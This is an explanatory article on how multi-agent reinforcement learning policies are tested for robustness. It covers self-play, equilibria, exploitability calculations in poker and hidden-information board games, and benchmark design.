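# Testbeds for evaluating the robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

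## Policies, self-play and the kinds of game

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The programs may compete, as in chess, work as a team, or do some of both, like cars at a junction. What each program learns depends on the others it trains with, and a program that does very well with those can do badly with one it hasn't encountered. Researchers test for this weakness using testbeds, which are games or simulators with a fixed procedure for evaluating what the programs have learned.

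### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a program that steers a robot or plays one side of a board game. At each step it receives an observation, which is the information available to it at that moment, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. One complete run, such as one game, is an episode.

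In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) built a small game with all of these parts to study failures in training. Two agents move around a ten-by-ten grid, and each paints the tile it stands on. Each agent observes 206 numbers that give the positions of both agents, the owner of every tile, which tiles are locked and how many steps remain. It has five actions: moving in one of four directions, or locking the current tile so that the opponent can never repaint it. An agent earns 0.1 for each tile gained and 0.5 for each new lock. The episode ends after 250 steps, and the agent with more tiles gets one extra point while the other loses one.

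An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to a probability for each action. In current work the rule is usually a neural network. Singh's network takes in the 206 numbers and outputs five probabilities. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. In some games, any player with a deterministic policy is at a disadvantage.

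Reinforcement learning is a search for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general theory; in its common form the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\Big]$$

where π is the policy, r<sub>t</sub> the reward at step t, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which actions were right. It begins by acting more or less at random. A typical training method then compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent could have expected at that point, and adjusts the network so that actions which beat the expectation become more probable and the others less so. Singh's agents went through 12,000 episodes of this per run. The training method is the recipe and the policy is one product of it, so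 a test of a single policy is only indirect evidence about the method.

### What changes when others learn too

A lone agent faces an environment whose rules stay put. With a second learner present they no longer do, at least from where the first one stands. Murphy writes the environment that agent i experiences as

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

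Here 𝒯 is the actual rules of the game, which give the probability that situation s turns into s′ once everyone has acted. The sum runs over everything the other agents might do, weighted by its probability under their policies π<sub>j</sub>. 𝒯<sub>i</sub> therefore changes whenever another agent updates its policy, even though the rules stay fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can therefore rise or fall even after the agent has stopped learning.

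The difficulty goes away if the other agents' policies are fixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exactly right when their policies are fixed and wrong while they learn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) makes the same distinction and adds that the optimal policy depends on what the other agents do.

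A policy therefore adapts to the agents it trained with, sometimes so closely that its results against them overstate its general skill. In the simulated air hockey of *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one agent trained only against a single baseline opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. The same agent lost 14.3 to 0.7 against an agent with the same configuration that had also trained against itself.

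### Three kinds of game

In a zero-sum game the players' rewards add up to zero, so with two players one can gain only what the other loses. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ.

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. For example, two people in separate rooms each press a left or right button, and both get one point if they press the same one and nothing otherwise. Their interests don't conflict, but a player can still fail with an unfamiliar partner. Someone who has learned always to press left gets a perfect score with a partner who does the same, but zero with one who always presses right.

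In most situations outside of games, the participants' interests partly agree. Games of this sort are called mixed-motive, and they belong to the general-sum class, which places no restriction on the rewards. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but if both defect for that reason, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

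### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock paper scissors can illustrate much of this field's vocabulary. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. The table gives the reward of the player who chooses the row, and the other player gets the negative of that reward.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed policy. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, assembled 43 programs that play this game, and one of the simplest chooses rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, rock earns an average of 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 points a throw, paper −0.4 and scissors 0, so the best response is to play rock every time. The program's exploitability,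 the average amount a best response wins from it, is therefore 0.4 points a throw. But a player who always plays rock loses every throw to one who always plays paper, so the best response to one opponent can be the worst possible response to another.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. Each row of the table averages zero, so every choice does equally well against an opponent who plays this way, and no deviation helps. No opponent can beat the equilibrium strategy on average, but it does not exploit weak opponents and only breaks even against a player who always throws rock.

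That safety holds only in two-player zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is bad for both players. The button game has one equilibrium in which both press left, another in which both press right, and a third in which both choose at random. A player from the first equilibrium scores nothing when paired with a player from the second, even though both are playing equilibrium strategies.

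Rock-paper-scissors is also the usual example of intransitive results. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the players can be ranked from worst to best. No such ranking exists when results run in a circle. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that players in such games often have to randomise among strategies, because no single one dominates. In testing, a new policy that beats the old one is therefore not necessarily better against any other opponent.

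### What a player knows when it must act

In Go, both players see the whole board and every past move, which game theorists call perfect information. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Simultaneous choices also count as hidden information. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the second player chooses. The second player could be in any of three situations and cannot tell which.

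An information state is everything a player knows when it must act, namely its observations so far and its own past actions. A policy can depend only on the information state. Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game that Murphy uses as an example, is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and then in a short betting round a player may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player holds the jack, declines to bet, and then faces a bet from the opponent. The game is in a different state depending on whether the opponent holds the queen or the king, but the first player's information state is the same, so it must fold with the same probability in both cases. Each player has only six information states (three cards, with two betting situations for each), so a complete policy consists of six probabilities.

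When the same two players play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, past throws give clues about what the opponent will do next. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues calculate that a learner that remembers only the last ten throws can face about 3.5 billion different histories. A neural network has to generalise across them, and it may do so badly in histories that never arose with the opponents it trained against.

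### Self-play and seeds

Training requires co-players, meaning other agents in the game, and the easiest to obtain are copies of the learner. In self-play, a policy trains with these copies, often including older versions. Murphy gives the example of chess, where swapping the two sides of the board lets one network play both White and Black. The opponent is always available and improves at the same pace as the learner. Zhang and colleagues recount that agents trained this way have developed strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker. Some researchers use "self-play" more loosely for two separate networks that learn against each other, as Singh's agents did.

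Murphy reports proofs that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. These proofs assume idealised learning, so they don't guarantee that a particular trained network has reached an equilibrium. With hidden information, or with rewards that don't sum to zero, self-play can cycle instead. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, ending up where it started even though each version beats the one before it.

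Changing only the random seed of a training run can also produce a different policy. The seed is the number that starts the sequence of random numbers used to set the network's initial weights and to sample actions. Singh trained ten agents with the same method but different seeds, and had each play at least 100 games against an opponent that moves at random. The best agent won 93.9% of its games and the weakest won 55.7%, a difference much too large to be explained by luck in the test games.

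Seeds matter even more where players must coordinate. In the button game, one run may settle on left and the next on right, and each will look flawless by itself. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested separately trained policies together, which is called cross-play, in a simple two-player game where the agents could see nearly everything. Agents lost 34.2% of their reward, on average, when their partner came from a separate run under identical conditions. Two other games in the same study showed no such loss, presumably because the players didn't need to coordinate.

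### What makes a testbed

Besides a game, a testbed needs co-players for the policy, a procedure that fixes who plays whom and for how long, and a score. In the benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues, the game is 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, the co-players are the 43 programs, and the procedure draws one of them at random for each episode. One of the scores is the policy's average return. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent tests, puts the policies under test into some of the player slots, fills the rest with agents kept out of training, and averages the reward over the tested players only. In any such design, the same policy can get a very different score in the same game if the co-players change.

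The most convenient co-player is a copy of the policy itself, and many training runs report results only against that copy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, these results are almost useless for measuring skill, since two identical players split their wins evenly however well they play. Singh observed this problem in a single training run of the painting game. After 8,000 episodes, the agent won 73.5% of its games against a randomly moving opponent, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against the agent it was training with stayed near 50% throughout, so the curve most people would have been watching did not show the drop.

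Singh describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two overspecialised policies. It is not an equilibrium if winning is what counts, because the training opponent could have raised its own win rate from about a half to more than three quarters by moving at random. The two agents had only become evenly matched, which is a much weaker condition. As a remedy, Singh tried putting the random player into one training episode in five, and the average win rate against it over ten seeds was 77.1%. But because the random player was now a training opponent too, a good score against it is no evidence of how those policies would do against an opponent they had never met.

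## What robustness means and what a small game holds fixed

A policy is robust if it keeps working when something changes. Calling a policy robust means little until researchers specify which changes count and how to combine the scores under those changes into a verdict. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often leave this open, so readers cannot tell whether a disturbance affected the observations, the partners, the rewards or the rules. They note that a policy may tolerate random noise and still fail when its partner follows a different convention.

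### The template

Most definitions of robustness fit one template. It has three parts: a policy π, a set U of possible changes, and a way of summing up the policy's return over them. Write J(π, u) for the expected return of π when change u is in force. The cautious summary is the worst case,

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{u\in U}J(\pi,u)$$

and the more familiar one is the average,

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p}\big[J(\pi,u)\big]$$

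where p gives the probability of each change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness as the average, though they observe that methods for training robust policies mostly aim at the worst case. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses that aim as a maximum over policies of the minimum over changes, which means looking for the policy whose worst case is highest.

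Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the choice matters. Let U contain three opponents, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors. The table gives the average reward per throw for three policies, including the scissors-favouring program from the previous section.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case | Average, opponents equally common | Average, half the opponents throw rock |
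|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The even mixture is best when policies are judged by their worst case. All three policies tie when the opponents are equally common, and always throwing paper scores highest when many opponents play rock, even though it has the lowest worst-case score.

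An average is therefore only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that the right distribution of opponents may be too difficult to identify, or may not exist at all. The worst case needs no probabilities, but a single extreme member of U can determine it. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, give an example from *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a reward for each soup they serve. A partner who just stands at the serving point reduces every policy's return to zero, so the worst case over all possible partners can't distinguish a good cook from a bad one.

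One way to avoid this is to restrict U to partners who could plausibly appear. Another, used in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), is to measure regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return any policy could have had under the same change. When the serving point is blocked, no policy can score, so every policy has zero regret and none is penalized.

### Four things that can change

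If U contains opponents, the template defines robustness to hostile play. When U contains every possible opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, the worst case is the negative of exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating exploitability exactly requires traversing the whole game tree, so for large games they train an opponent to look for weaknesses instead.

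If U contains partners, the template defines robustness to unfamiliar partners. Here the average over a sensible set of partners is usually more informative than the worst case, as the blocked serving point illustrates.

The third kind of change is a disturbance, meaning noise or a fault in what the agents observe or do. In the action tests of Li and colleagues, the policy that actually acts is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\pi+\epsilon\,\hat{\pi}$$

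where π̂ is a random or deliberately harmful policy. Its weight ε is 0.1 when the disturbance affects every agent and 0.2 when it affects only one. They treat resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance has ended, as a separate property.

Finally, U can contain altered environments, such as a heavier object to lift or a different map. The same study generally defines robustness as an average, but for altered environments it samples 50 runs with different physical settings and reports the worst one. A number labeled "robustness" could therefore be either an average or a worst case.

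Changes can also be combined. Samvelyan requires a robust agent in a competitive game to do well against any opponent in any variation of the environment, because an opponent's strengths may show only in certain environments. Each member of U is then a pair of an opponent and an environment. A tester cannot infer one kind of robustness from another. Li and colleagues found that policies able to withstand noise in all agents' actions may fail when the noise affects a single agent's observations.

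### High scores and small drops

Many studies report a drop, the return under training conditions minus the return under changed ones. A small drop does not show that a policy is robust, because a policy that is equally poor everywhere has no drop at all. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about random policies and recommends reporting test performance first, with the drop as a supplement. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), several baseline methods had small drops because they did badly on both the training levels and the test levels.

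In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) proposes a simple check, which is to run a random policy on the levels used to test trained policies. The experiments used ProcGen, a suite of single-player video games with computer-generated levels, and tested policies on 100 levels they had not trained on. In the game *heist*, the trained policies averaged 2.88 on the new levels and random play averaged 3.15, so the results gave no sign that training had taught the policies anything transferable. Random play does not always score near zero, and in *fruitbot* it scored −2.66.

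Keshari also found that the score can depend heavily on how the tester turns probabilities into actions. In *miner*, where random play scored 1.17, the same policies scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action.

A high average return doesn't establish robustness. Among the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs in the benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues, Phasenbott wins an average of 232 points per 1,000 throws, but another program beats it by 112. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be exploited, but it wins nothing on average. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average return nor worst-case loss is enough alone, and their combined score subtracts the loss to the worst opponent from the average return. The best program in the benchmark, Greenberg, averages 288 points and loses at most about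 4 to any opponent, so the two aims are compatible, at least within this group.

Some weaknesses are much rarer than Phasenbott's. Suppose a policy fails badly in one episode out of 10,000. A test of 100 episodes will miss the failure 99% of the time, and the average reward will look excellent, but a million episodes of real use will produce about a hundred failures. Knott and colleagues make this argument against relying on average reward. They also found that starting training from more varied situations improved their agents' results on hand-written tests of unusual cases but lowered the average reward, so a tester who looked only at the average would have chosen the less robust agents. Samvelyan searched for rare failures in a simulated football policy whose developers said it had mastered the game, and found situations in which it shot into its own goal.

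The drop can also be misleading when a policy plays with partners. In the button game from the previous section, matching presses score a point. A policy that always presses left scores 1 with its own copy. If half of all strangers press left and half press right, it averages 0.5 with strangers, a drop of 0.5. A policy that presses at random averages 0.5 with everybody and has no drop. The two do equally well with strangers on average, and the first looks more fragile only because it scores better with itself. Their worst cases differ, because the first policy scores 0 with a partner who always presses right, while the random policy still averages 0.5.

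A change of co-players can even raise the score. Neural MMO is a game in which many agents compete to complete tasks. In the first stage of a competition built on it, the organisers filled all 128 places with copies of a single submitted policy. In the second, the better submissions played against one another on new maps. The top score was 17.09 in the first stage and 25.21 in the second. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that strong opponents hinder a policy, so a strong policy surrounded by its own copies can look worse than it is.

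### What an experimenter can control

Records of a policy in use can show that it failed, but they often leave the cause unclear. Games have several properties that make the cause easier to find.

A small game's program defines everything that can happen in it, so an experimenter can create any situation and work out what a competent player would do. In one test by Knott and colleagues, a finished soup sat on a kitchen counter and the agent only had to pick it up and deliver it. If the agent doesn't, the policy is at fault, whereas in a field recording the same failure might be due to an event that the sensors missed.

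In a small game, two policies can be tested against exactly the same co-player, with its memory wiped between tests. People learn from each encounter and adjust to the policy, so if it does worse in its second month of use, its users may have changed. Testing against a frozen co-player rules out that explanation.

Experiments in a simulator are easy to repeat, so very large samples are easy to get. Knott and colleagues first tried testing with real people, whose behaviour varied so much that only huge samples would have given a clear answer. A measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. Experimenters can also repeat the training, which lets them distinguish a good training method from a lucky random seed. Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs to compare methods, which took over 345,000 processor hours, or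 about 49 hours a run. That is a lot of computing by academic standards, but nobody could run 7,000 trials of a new driving policy on public roads.

A small game also lets testers change one factor at a time. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, developers can train their agents in a game as much as they like, but the agents never meet the test co-players before the test, so a poor result can't be due to an unfamiliar map. By contrast, when a company moves its self-driving cars to another city, the roads, the weather and the other drivers all change at once, and a rise in accidents could come from any of them.

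In a few games, a computer can calculate exactly how exploitable a policy is. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that do this for five games with millions of information states, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. They object to very small games because success there depends too much on numerical precision. An exact calculation covers every possible opponent. Without one, an experimenter knows only the worst opponent found so far. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, the most damaging opponent within the group won an average of 316 points per 1,000 throws from each program, while opponents that Lanctot and colleagues trained to exploit the programs won 420. A longer search might have found opponents that won even more.

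### Opponents from competitions

An experimenter who designs both a policy and its test opponents may overlook the same strategy twice. Competitions reduce this risk because entrants work independently of the experimenter and want to win. Of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, 25 were competition entries and the other 18 were seed programs, some deliberately weak. Someone who only needed a few test opponents would be unlikely to write a program like the winner of the first competition, which makes several predictions of its opponent's next throw, works out replies that allow for the opponent predicting its play, and uses whichever strategy has done best so far.

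Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, collected 1,920 programs from an annual contest at Tsinghua University that introduces a new game each year. Their benchmark has 12 of these games, each with 44 to 323 opponents. They tested AI agents that write and revise game-playing code, but the same opponents could also be used to test policies trained by reinforcement learning. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six games, and no agent did so in the other six. Such a ranking is a limited test of robustness because the archived programs were written to beat one another and cannot adapt to a newcomer. A program can rank first against the programs people happened to submit and still be easy to exploit.

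### The price of smallness

Starting every episode in the same way makes a game easier to control, but it may also make the game too easy, because a policy can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of battles in which each agent controls one army unit. They trained "blind" policies that could see only the time step and their own identity number. These policies did as well as policies with full observations in several scenarios, and failed to learn to play well in only four. The new version randomises the teams and starting positions in each episode, and blind policies no longer succeeded after this change.

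Other benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 cooperative scenarios in which agents see only part of the situation and should, in theory, need to remember what they saw earlier. Only 43% of them required memory for a high score. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise concludes that many common benchmarks require neither reasoning over time nor behaviour grounded in observations. A good score in a game that doesn't require memory is weak evidence that the policy could cope if memory did matter.

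Size may not be the cause, though. Only one suite passed all of Tessera and colleagues' tests in every scenario, and it was one of the simplest, with a few particles moving on a plane. In one of its tasks, a stationary speaker knows the goal and has to guide a listener using a very narrow message channel. Agents with memory did clearly better there because the designers had given the two players different information.

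A game's designers choose its rules, and the game can expose only the failures those rules allow. For example, a kitchen game without hot surfaces can't test whether a policy would burn its partner. How much such omissions matter has to be determined empirically, by measuring the game's predictive validity, which is the degree to which scores in the game match the order or level of scores in the setting of interest.

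## Exploitability in games small enough to solve

When researchers test a policy against chosen opponents, the results depend on which opponents they choose. In a small enough two-player zero-sum game, a computer can instead work out the most damaging opponent possible. Researchers can then calculate exploitability, the average amount that this opponent wins, without playing any test games.

### The formula

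A complete policy for a two-player game has to cover both seats, because the players often have different roles. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, one of them moves first. Call the two halves of the policy π₁ and π₂, and write J(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected return when they meet. Player 2's return is the negative of that. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac{1}{2}(H-L),\qquad H=\max_{\sigma}J(\sigma,\pi_2),\qquad L=\min_{\tau}J(\pi_1,\tau)$$

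H is the highest return that any player 1 policy σ can get against π₂, and L is the lowest return that any player 2 policy τ can hold π₁ to. H minus L is the total a challenger who knows the whole policy can expect to win by playing optimally against it once from each seat. Half of that total is the challenger's average winnings per game.

The seats in rock-paper-scissors are identical, so the scissors-favouring program from the first section loses 0.4 points a throw to its best response, constant rock, in either seat. H is 0.4, L is −0.4, and half the difference is 0.4. Constant rock has an exploitability of 1, and uniform play has 0. A player who threw uniformly as player 1 but always threw rock as player 2 would have an exploitability of 0.5, since the challenger could profit in only one seat.

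Zero exploitability means the two halves of the policy form a Nash equilibrium. J(π₁, π₂) always lies between L and H, because a best response does at least as well as the half it replaces. When L and H are equal, J(π₁, π₂) equals both, so a challenger who replaces either half gains nothing.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that, by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928, every such game has a value, which is a return that player 1 can secure against any opponent and that player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. A policy with zero exploitability secures this value from both seats, so no opponent can expect to do better than break even against it over equal numbers of games in each seat. The policy can still expect to lose from one seat. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, for example, the value is about 0.67 to the first player, so a perfect second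 player loses by that much on average to a perfect first player.

Some researchers report the sum without dividing it by two, usually calling it NashConv, which would be 0.8 instead of 0.4 for the scissors-favouring program. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) halves the sum, describing exploitability as the average loss to a best response across the two seats. All exploitability figures in this section are halved.

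### Finding a best response when cards are hidden

Kuhn poker has three cards and a single bet of one chip, so it is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the policy under test chooses between its two options at random, with equal probability. The challenger moves first and tries to win as much as possible.

The calculation starts at the end of the game. Suppose the challenger holds the queen, declined to bet, and now faces a bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king. The calculation weights each possibility by the probability of that deal multiplied by the probability that the opponent would bet with that card. A random player bets equally often with both, so the weights are equal. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of zero, while folding loses the one chip already in the pot, so the challenger should call. If the opponent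 bet only with the king, all the weight would be on the king and the challenger should fold.

The challenger can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to choose one action for the whole information state. A program that chose separately for each situation would call against the jack and fold against the king, averaging 0.5 chips here instead of zero. This would overstate the policy's exploitability, because the challenger's action would depend on a card it can't see.

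Now step back to the challenger's opening move with the queen. If it declines to bet, the opponent declines too half the time, and comparing cards then averages zero. The other half of the time it faces a bet, which is also worth zero. If it bets, the opponent folds half the time and gives up one chip, and otherwise calls, which averages zero. Betting is therefore worth 0.5 chips and is the better move. The same steps for every card and both seats give the challenger these winnings, in chips per hand:

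| Challenger's card | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| King | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4167 |

Half of 0.5 plus 0.4167 is 0.4583, the exploitability of random play.

A best response never needs to randomise, because a mixture of actions at any information state is worth the weighted average of their values, which can't be higher than the best of them. An equilibrium policy often has to randomise to remain unpredictable. Finding a best response is also much easier than finding an equilibrium. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that one backward pass is enough when the opponent is fixed, whereas an equilibrium solver must keep revising both players' policies in response to each other.

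### Kuhn and Leduc poker

For years, researchers measured exploitability mostly in Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. Leduc uses six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting, the dealer turns over a shared card and a second round begins. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. Kuhn has 12 information states across the two players, and Leduc has 936.

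Both games are in BluffJAX, a library of ten hidden-information games that runs on graphics processors. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports that random play has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn, which matches the value calculated by hand, and 2.3736 in Leduc. These figures are in chips per hand, and Leduc's second betting round allows bigger pots, so they don't show that random play is five times worse in Leduc.

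Reddi and colleagues tested several solvers and learning methods on the two games. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) goes through the whole game repeatedly. For each information state, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. The average of its policies approaches a Nash equilibrium. A hundred iterations of CFR were enough for near-optimal play. Deep CFR, which replaces the table of totals with neural networks, came close to equilibrium in Kuhn but performed poorly in Leduc.

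Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, trained by self-play on ten million samples, beat the random baseline by a fair margin in Kuhn poker, but their exploitability tended to fluctuate during training instead of settling. Both improved when combined with neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns a best response while another imitates the average of past play. Even then, neither reached equilibrium in Leduc poker, a tiny game by reinforcement learning standards.

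Rudolph and colleagues argue that results like these are weak evidence of how algorithms will perform in larger games. In a tiny game, the learner keeps returning to the same few information states, and a low score depends on getting the probabilities in each of them almost exactly right. In a large game, most information states never come up in training, so the learner needs a policy that plays well in situations it has not seen, and small numerical errors matter less. Ten million samples average more than 10,000 visits to each of Leduc's 936 information states, but in a game with 27 million information states they must leave most of them unvisited.

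Tiny games remain useful for finding bugs. Rudolph and colleagues themselves reproduced known Leduc results to check their rewritten version of neural fictitious self-play. But a method may do best in Leduc because it is precise, and precision is not what a researcher interested in unfamiliar situations wants to measure.

### Five larger games

The usual alternative was to play policies against each other in large games, where cyclic results make rankings hard to interpret. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, software that covers five games much larger than Leduc but still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

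In this version of Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making claims about all four dice, such as "two dice showing four". Each new claim must raise the number of dice, or raise the face value without lowering the number of dice. Instead of making a claim, a player can call the other a liar, and both then reveal their dice. The player who made the last claim wins if it was true and loses otherwise.

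The other four games are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, each with two rule sets. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. Dark Hex likewise hides the opponent's pieces in the board game Hex. The board is a rhombus of nine hexagonal cells, and one player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom while the other tries to connect left to right. In both games, a player who picks an occupied cell tries another under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

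*Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe Challenge* (Farina, 2024), an exercise for an MIT class, gives a sample game under the abrupt rules. The first player marks the top left corner, and the second player marks the centre. The first player then tries the centre, learns that it is occupied, and loses the turn. The second player takes the top middle square and, after one more mark by the first player, completes the middle column. Before its last mark, the first player knew only that its corner attempt had succeeded and its centre attempt had failed, so it did not know that its opponent held a second square. An information state in this game is the ordered list of a player's attempts and their outcomes, which is why a nine-square board can produce millions of them. Students had to submit a probability for each of the nine squares in every information state.

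The table gives the size of the five games, their value to the first player, and the exploitability that two solvers reached after 512 iterations. Discounted CFR is a variant of CFR that gives less weight to early iterations. Wins count as 1 and losses as −1, so the highest possible exploitability is 1.

| Game | Information states | Value to first player | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
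| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Dark Hex, abrupt | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.0296 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.0108 | 0.0004 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, abrupt | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.0162 | 0.0004 |

These solvers store a separate entry for every information state, so their scores show what is achievable, not what a neural network would learn. Rudolph and colleagues did their 7,000 training runs on the same five games.

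Classical Dark Hex is unusual among the five games because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Rudolph and colleagues verified this by calculating the strategy's exact expected return against a random opponent, which was 1, the maximum. A random opponent plays every legal sequence of moves with some probability, so a perfect return means that no sequence can beat the strategy. A policy can therefore reach zero exploitability in this game, at least as first player, without learning to randomise. Rudolph and colleagues also acknowledge that four of the five games are rather alike.

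### Making the calculation feasible

Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about 27 billion game states, too many to store and examine one by one on an ordinary computer. exp-a-spiel uses a more compact description, the sequence form, which is roughly a thousand times smaller than the full game tree. For each information state and action, it stores a single number, the product of the player's own probabilities for all the actions leading up to and including that one. If x and y are the resulting lists for the two players, player 1's expected return is

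$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=x^{\top}Ay$$

where the matrix A contains the rewards, multiplied by the probability of any dice rolls. With π₂ fixed, the program first calculates Ay. This does the weighting of hidden states from the poker example for all of player 1's information states at once. It then works backwards through those information states and picks the best action in each. Repeating the process with the seats exchanged gives the other half of the formula.

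Storing the whole matrix would take too much memory, so the program generates entries as it needs them and then discards them. In the board games, it divides the work among processor cores after the first two moves, for which there are 81 combinations. In Liar's Dice, all the chance events happen at the start and all the claims are public, so the program can process many combinations of dice together for each sequence of claims.

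The whole calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. In a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, OpenSpiel, the standard library for such games, took 527 seconds to find a best response, while exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds. With five-sided dice, OpenSpiel ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

Exact calculation is sometimes possible in far larger games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, and a computer examining three billion a second would need about ten years to visit them all. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Their program groups states that have the same bets and shared cards and differ only in the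 players' private cards. For each group, it calculates once how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, then reuses the result for up to 1,326 hands that the challenger might hold. It also treats suits as interchangeable where they make no difference, which shrinks the game tree by a factor of 21.5.

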